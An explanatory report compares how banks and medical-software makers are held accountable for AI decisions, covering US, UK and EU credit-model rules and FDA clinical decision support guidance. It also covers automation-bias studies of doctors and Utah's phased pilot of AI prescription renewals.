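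The biggest change may be in enforcement. SR 26-2 states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", a sentence that SR 11-7 does not contain. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. But if an examiner finds that a bank never compared predicted defaults with actual ones, the examiner cannot criticise it just for departing from the guidance and would have to argue that the omission was unsafe or unsound. In Bovens's terms, the forum can still ask questions but has more difficulty imposing consequences. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

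The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on both safety and legal compliance. Model risk guidance now gives no special treatment to scores that decide who gets a loan.

### The gap for generative and agentic AI

The bank's credit-scoring model stays within SR 26-2 even if it uses machine learning. A language model that read applicants' bank statements and recommended which loans to refuse would fall outside it, because the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out sequences of actions. In a footnote, the agencies call these models "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's existing risk management "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for anything the document does not cover. This approach is sensible because detailed rules could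 soon be out of date, but it gives banks the least direction on the tools they have the least experience of checking.

The agencies planned to gather more information first. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, they promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to the consultancy briefing *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (CRA, 2026), and it does not appear to have come out by early December. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that regulators were also questioning banks privately but had not yet told them what to do. In May, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future", according to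 the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

On 4 November 2026, without waiting for the request, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI, including in credit decisions. The bulletin announcing it is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026) because the agency, citing a recent executive order, now uses that term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework covers ordinary commercial tools.

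OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend more on the consequences of failure than on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, a language model that recommends refusing loans would need closer control than one that summarises files for a loan officer.

The OCC's framework covers both a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the choice may depend on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, whether an action can be reversed and the number of actions. A bank may also name accountable executives and an owner for each use. The framework sets no enforceable requirements. The OCC wrote it with the help of AI and notes that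 a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for inspecting AI, which state examiners may use. Two neighbouring banks with the same language model could therefore get different questions about it, depending on who supervises them.

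### Named managers in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom puts more weight on naming the person who must answer for a failure. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had often escaped personal responsibility because decisions were collective. Parliament responded with the senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Regulators must approve people before they take up the most senior roles, and each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities.

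If a bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager only if it shows that they failed to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. This addresses Bovens's problem of many hands by deciding in advance who will answer for a failure.

When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018, many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its outsourcing properly. The platform wasn't an AI system, but a manager who buys a credit model from a supplier could face the same kind of case.

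The PRA's model guidance, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate how much capital they need. It expects each bank to make a senior manager responsible for the whole system of model risk management. SR 26-2 also recommends clear individual responsibilities, but it leaves the bank to assign them and creates no personal duty to a regulator. Neither document gives a refused applicant anyone to question, because the British manager answers to the regulator.

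### Can a human in the loop last?

British banks and officials have spent much of 2026 discussing whether people can keep approving what AI systems do. Some of this discussion began in late 2025, at three roundtables the Bank of England held with banks and insurers. Participants supported the PRA's general approach, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. But several also thought that traditional validation would stop working as generative and agentic AI spread, because it relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They thought agentic AI also challenged the human-in-the-loop approach, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do.

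Regulated firms have an interest in cheaper compliance, so their views are not neutral evidence. Still, they are right that a validator can inspect the weights in a simple scorecard but cannot trace a language model's recommendation through billions of parameters in the same way.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar debate on 9 February among experts from finance, technology companies and universities. Their views do not represent the policy of the Bank or of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, as well as its outputs. That is hard to reconcile with the roundtable participants' hope of relying less on a model's inner workings. Other members warned that an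 emergency switch could itself cause damage, for example if turning off one system also blocked payments elsewhere.

The consortium also discussed whether "human in the loop" should have one definition for all sectors. A single approach may not suit uses that need different kinds of explanation. However, one member cautioned against separate definitions for each sector, because AI companies sell the same tools to many industries and need clarity. A shared definition still allows different duties, since the term can mean the same thing in a bank and a hospital even if only one of them must have a human in the loop.

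The most prominent doubts came from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England. In her 30 June speech, *Agents of change*, she said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does, and suggested that finance may need more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026), for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

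Breeden was talking about agents that trade in financial markets or make payments, and these may act too fast for a person to approve each step. A loan applicant can often wait a day while someone reads the file. Speed is therefore a weaker argument against human approval in lending, though the cost of reading thousands of files is a real obstacle. A bank could reasonably keep a human in the loop for loan refusals and a human on the loop for card payments.

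The Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026 under Sheldon Mills, bears more directly on retail lending. It looks at how AI could change retail financial services over the long term and how regulators may need to respond as firms and consumers hand over more tasks to AI.

The senior managers regime could still work without a human in the loop, because it never required anyone to approve each decision. If an agent refused a thousand applicants overnight, the responsible manager would still have to answer for it. But to show that they had taken reasonable steps, the manager could no longer point to an officer's signature on each refusal. They would need test results, limits on the agent's powers, alerts, and proof that someone could stop the agent in time.

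### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American borrowers have a right to information that doesn't depend on model risk guidance. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "Debts too high for your income" could be specific enough if it was a main reason for the refusal, but citing only the bank's internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not.

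The official commentary on Regulation B describes one way for a lender that uses a points-based score to identify its reasons for denying credit. The lender compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the cut-off and finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. If the largest gap were in debt, for example, debt would come first in the letter to the applicant.

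| Factor | Average points near the cut-off | Applicant's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Repayment history | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The same commentary lets lenders compare the applicant with the average of all applicants instead, which can change the order of the reasons. The problem is harder with machine learning models, where the effect of debt may depend on the age of accounts, income and many other factors. Different methods of dividing the score among these factors can then produce different main reasons for the same refusal, and each may be defensible.

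In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, said that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. A year later it warned lenders against choosing the closest item on a standard list when the real reason was something else. For instance, if a model lowered someone's score because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. These statements were guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act.

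Regulation B does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or give the applicant a right to have a person reconsider the application. Its commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report to refuse an application must identify the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

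### When a score is a decision in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

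Lenders often buy a score from a credit agency and then make the decision themselves. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a German applicant a loan after receiving a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

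The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision, and the lender would usually not know how the agency calculated the score.

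The ruling makes the quality of human oversight legally important. If a loan officer reads each file and often departs from the score, the lender may not be drawing strongly on it. An officer who signs refusals without reading the files does little to take the score outside Article 22. A court would have to examine what officers do in practice, so records of how often they overrule the score could become evidence.

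In February 2025, the Court considered what explanation people are entitled to, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer wanted to know what that information had to include.

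The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency could tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the loan case, it might say that the applicant would have passed with debts of €9,000 instead of €14,000. This is more useful than an American letter listing "debts too high", because it tells the applicant how much would have to change.

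The agency cannot avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the agency's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. This is a practical compromise because an official can check the model's details even where the public cannot, but it may be slow for someone who needs a phone or a loan this month.

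Whether a credit decision was solely automated matters less under a newer EU law on consumer credit, Directive 2023/2225. The directive covers credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the check and for a person to review the decision. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

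### One model, two kinds of transparency

The bank's supervisor and rejected applicants receive different information because they need it for different purposes. The table applies the five questions to the credit model, using the GDPR for the European applicant and assuming that Article 22 applies.

| Question | US bank supervisor | Refused applicant in the US | Refused applicant in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
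| Who must act? | The bank | The lender | Whoever made the automated decision, which may be a credit agency |
| For whom? | Examiners | The applicant | The applicant |
| About what? | The model's design, validation and results across all borrowers | The principal reasons for this refusal | How the system used this person's data to reach the result |
| When? | During supervision | Generally within 30 days of a completed application, or later on request if the lender first offers the reasons | On request, normally within a month |
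| With what consequence? | Action if the bank broke the law or was unsafe or unsound | Lawsuits or action by regulators if the lender gives no proper reasons | Complaints, court action and usually a right to human review |

If the bank's records wrongly attribute a missed payment to an applicant, an examiner reviewing results for 10,000 borrowers would be very unlikely to notice. The applicant would probably spot the mistake on reading "missed payment" in the letter, and could ask for a correction.

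A model that penalises short credit histories could refuse recent immigrants far more often than other people with the same ability to repay. Each refused applicant would receive a letter truthfully giving "short credit history" as the reason, but none of them could see the pattern. An examiner with data on all applicants could find it, but would have to look for it, because a test of whether accepted borrowers repaid would not reveal it. The public would have even less information, because none of these duties requires the bank to publish a bias audit of the kind New York City requires for hiring software.

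A bank needs the same records to reliably explain a credit refusal to the applicant and reconstruct it for an examiner. The AI Act partly reflects this overlap by letting banks keep a high-risk system's logs with their other financial records.

Applicants' challenges could also give the supervisor better information. When someone proves that a refusal was wrong, the bank learns about an error that outcomes analysis would have missed. It could pass these cases to the people who validate the model, but neither SR 26-2 nor Regulation B requires it to.

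## Software that advises doctors

In the United States, the quality of the explanation that medical software gives doctors can determine whether the regulator examines the software, whereas a bank supervisor can examine a credit model regardless of how well the bank explains its refusals.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Clinical decision support software gives doctors information or recommendations about patients, such as a list of suitable drugs. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a device, so its developers do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets this exemption.

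### The four criteria

Software has to meet all four of the Act's criteria to escape regulation as a device.

| Criterion | What the software must do | A product that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor | Software that measures a nodule on a CT scan |
| 2. Information | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as diagnoses, test results or clinical guidelines | Software that recommends drugs from a file of a patient's genetic variants |
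| 3. Role | Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Software that calculates insulin doses for patients to use themselves |
| 4. Independent review | Enable the professional to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software | Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection |

The first two criteria concern data. Software that analyses a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a device because the stream counts as a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information. Software that analyses scans is always a device, even if it explains its results very well.

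The FDA recommends that developers give doctors enough information to review the software's advice independently. Developers should state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including which patients the test data covered. With each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and warn the doctor if any data is missing. Developers should provide an adequate explanation even if the software is complex or proprietary, and should put the most useful information first so that doctors are not overloaded.

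### One product on each side of the line

Two of the FDA's example programs differ only on independent review. One lists treatments for kidney failure, and the other lists follow-up options after a mammogram (a breast X-ray). The second works from the radiologist's written report rather than the image.

| What the doctor gets | Kidney failure program | Mammogram follow-up program |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Clearly stated | Clearly stated |
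| Time to review | Enough | Enough |
| Data used | Clearly identified | Not adequately disclosed |
| Basis for the recommendations | Named clinical guidelines and a plain description of the algorithm and its testing | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, without details such as the patients' ethnicity or breast density |
| Reasons for this patient's result | How the patient's details match the guidelines, and whether any data is missing | No information on the variables that mattered most |
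| Legal status | Not a device | Device |

The mammogram program's developer could avoid FDA regulation by disclosing more, without changing the algorithm, and nothing in the example suggests that the program gives worse advice. The EU AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems, whereas the US rule makes them conditions for avoiding regulation, so the doctor's review replaces the regulator's.

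This is reasonable for software that works like an electronic textbook, since a doctor can look up the guideline and check whether it fits the patient. But the criterion concerns what the developer intends and provides, not what doctors do with it. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it does not generally expect them to measure how often doctors catch a wrong recommendation. Developers also decide for themselves whether their product qualifies and, unlike developers who use the AI Act's exemption, do not have to register it.

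### What changed in January 2026

In the 2022 version of the guidance, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options. It treated a program that named a single drug as a device, even if only one was suitable. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

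The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the Act. Software that gives a single recommendation is therefore still legally a device, and the agency could resume enforcing the rules without new legislation. The FDA also has not explained how a developer should judge that only one option is appropriate.

The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, but its main reason has changed. In 2022 it treated urgency as a problem under the third criterion, which concerns the software's role. It now argues that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. For instance, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. The FDA has still not defined "time-critical", so developers of software for decisions that take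 two or three days have to guess whether the term applies.

The agency also expects automation bias to increase when doctors have little time. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the FDA for supporting this concern with a single article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. There is much newer evidence from medicine, and some of it also casts doubt on the exemption for non-urgent decisions.

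The new guidance contains little about AI, and Covington thinks it does not settle how the FDA will regulate chatbots for doctors. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the discussion paper bases risk on how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be.

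*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This would not help a doctor who uses exempt software, because the FDA does not oversee it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, suggests that doctors face legal risk whether they follow or reject a recommendation. They may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong one, and for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one.

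### When the suggestion is wrong

The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors who can check a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

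| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems that hospitals use. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

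Doctors can also miss something because the software did not flag it. In a 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

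This weakness may have more to do with taking advice in general than with AI. In another experiment, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which participants gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. People more often give outside advice a weight of around 30%. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, which protected them from its errors but may also have led them to underuse accurate advice.

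Software that reads mammograms or tissue slides always counts as a device because it analyses images, so the products in these experiments are not exempt. But the exemption depends on doctors checking the software's advice, and the experiments test whether they do.

### Whether explanations help

An experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, also from 2023, comes closer to the independent review criterion because it tested explanations. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the researchers showed 457 clinicians short descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

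The standard model's predictions, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). The biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. The explanations were images highlighting what had influenced the model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that some of them plainly showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, yet the clinicians still did badly.

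A highlighted image provides much less than the FDA asks for, and a written explanation may work better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups received advice from the language model GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

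Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The single diagnosis and the ranked list did not significantly improve accuracy. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the list adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists with the other two formats followed wrong advice in roughly 25% to 31% of cases.

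In this experiment, doctors were more likely to accept a wrong answer at the top of a list than one given as a single recommendation, even though a list might seem to leave them more freedom. This counts against the FDA's 2022 preference for lists, and the 2026 change on single recommendations may therefore be less risky than it looks.

Some of the gain from step-by-step reasoning, however, came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first item when it gave a list. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but not when they looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong.

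### Doctors trained to use AI

If explanations are not enough, a hospital might train its doctors to be sceptical of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026), a randomised trial, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

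The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% for physicians given unaltered recommendations and 73.3% for those given the flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Physicians with unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

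This trial is closer to the exempt category than the imaging experiments were, because it tested written advice on diagnosis and the physicians had some time to think. They could also ignore the software. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial could not measure how much the training helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

### The evidence that AI helps

Hospitals use these tools because they often improve results. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. MIT Sloan reports that combinations were most promising for creating content and for tasks where people outperformed the AI.

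A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool would care most about the comparison with doctors alone, which favours AI. A regulator that relies on doctors to catch the AI's errors also needs to know whether doctors improve on the AI, and the average result on that question is discouraging. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they cannot show how doctors work with current models, but doctors will outperform models on fewer tasks as the models improve.

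In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American physicians worked through complex clinical vignettes, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access to it may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

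The best evidence of benefit comes from screening real patients. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method of two readers, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the lower workload did not seem to lead to more missed tumours. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

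In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that flagged suspicious tissue in real time raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But doctors may become dependent on such prompts. At four Polish centres, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the centres introduced similar software. The comparison covered only the three months before and the three months after, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

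Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening because the doctor can easily check a flag by looking at the marked spot. To check a diagnosis written in fluent prose, the doctor has to redo much of the diagnostic work. This would explain the results well, but nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, the exemption covers some of the advice that is hardest to check.

### How far simulated cases can be trusted

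Most of the evidence on how doctors respond to wrong advice comes from simulations. Researchers include far more errors than doctors would normally see, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases. The doctors cannot examine the patient or order another test, and no patient is harmed if they are careless. These conditions could exaggerate the problem, but they could also understate it, because in practice a doctor who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row may stop checking.

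Evidence from practice is mixed. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes, so clinicians kept fewer than half of them out of the record. However, existing risks to the patient were fully mitigated in 118 visits.

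A later trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious harm to the software. Bad advice can therefore reach a patient's notes without changing the patient's health, at least over two weeks and for conditions seen in primary care.

Some evidence also suggests that doctors do not simply copy what AI writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a statistical classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot from those of doctors who did not. However, the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have caught them.

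### Reviews that work better

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by the team that ran the Pakistani trial, is the most direct test of a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also received two nudges. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other gave each recommendation a number and a traffic light, based on the average rating by three AI models from different families.

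The physicians with the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or quite small. Because Qazi and colleagues tested the two nudges together, the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light is a second opinion from other models. It may work well for errors that researchers have planted in one model's advice, but if all the models make the same mistake on their own, a green light could make the doctor more confident in the wrong advice.

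Hospitals could also make it easier for doctors to disagree with the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label when this took extra effort. The task was not medical diagnosis, but the same could easily happen in a hospital where accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason. A hospital that wants reasons on record should probably ask for them in both cases.

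Another approach is to withhold some of the AI's recommendations, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin report can reduce automation bias. Many hospitals might instead ask doctors to form their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. This is plausible, but Sánchez found no evaluation of its effect on diagnostic performance. The rate at which doctors override the software is also hard to interpret, because a rate near zero could mean that they have stopped checking or that the software is very accurate.

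Even a careful doctor cannot detect some of the software's faults. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the company Epic to warn of sepsis. Independent researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees alerts for one patient at a time cannot work out these rates, because doing so requires comparing the alerts with what happened to thousands of patients. Under its independent review criterion, the FDA asks developers to give doctors the results of the developers' own tests, but it does not require anyone to repeat those tests in the hospital that uses the software.

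## Utah's AI prescription renewals

The medical software described so far advises a doctor, who then decides. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that could remove the doctor from some prescription renewals. An AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. In the first phase, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, but under the plan, that check ends if the early results are good.

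American law limits prescribing to licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed special permission. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for one product for a limited time to learn how it performs. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Although it is titled a draft, the Office, the company and the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors, signed it in October 2025.

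### From request to pharmacy

Under the agreement, a patient must prove their identity and upload a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic charges a $4 fee, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and how well the drug is working. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

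The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defends the pilot partly by arguing that ordinary renewals can involve little scrutiny. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that clinic doctors often work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and that Utah pharmacists may already give some emergency refills from dispensing records alone. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. But a dispensing record shows only that a patient collected their pills, not whether their kidneys are getting worse. The office concedes that a full medical record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have.

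### Three phases

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Afterwards |

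Press accounts differ from the agreement in two places. MedPage Today (2026) quoted a state spokesperson saying that phase one covers the first 250 prescriptions "of each medication class", but the agreement counts 250 patients in total. Its drug list has nine classes, so the spokesperson's version would mean 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample in phase two. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision in that phase and allows sampling only in phase three. These are the terms as signed, though the Office can amend the plan in writing.

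In phase one, a human reviews the renewals, both to stop bad ones and to produce evidence for deciding whether the review can end. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight for as long as a high-risk system is in use. Utah's plan is more like the training of a junior doctor, whose seniors check less as they gain confidence in the doctor's work. In *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, the Office lists a "digital residency" among its ideas for long-term regulation.

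Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with the AI and, later, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. It must also log every decision point for review, so an auditor would have records to examine. The state has said that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two. But unlike a residency, which has exams, the agreement sets no threshold for passing, such as a minimum rate at which doctors must agree with the AI.

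### The first results

In May 2026 the state published data from the first five months. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests to make them easier to compare, but the real sample was small.

| Result | Published share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of those | 655 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of those | 698 |
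| AI passed the case to a doctor | 28% | 280 |
| Doctor called that overly cautious | 31% of those | 87 |

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that when the first doctor did not agree, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed the case. Because second doctors saw only these disputed cases, their opinions could raise the 91% agreement rate but not lower it, which makes the 97% generous. However, the remaining 3% were not necessarily dangerous renewals, and *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

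The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The company needs them to agree with the AI at a high rate to reach the next phase, and doctors who check an AI's recommendation are prone to automation bias, though nobody has shown that these reviewers were lenient. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay and the AI didn't ask, the reviewer might approve the renewal for the same reason the AI did. Independent reviewers could address the conflict of interest, but they would need other medical records to find this kind of error.

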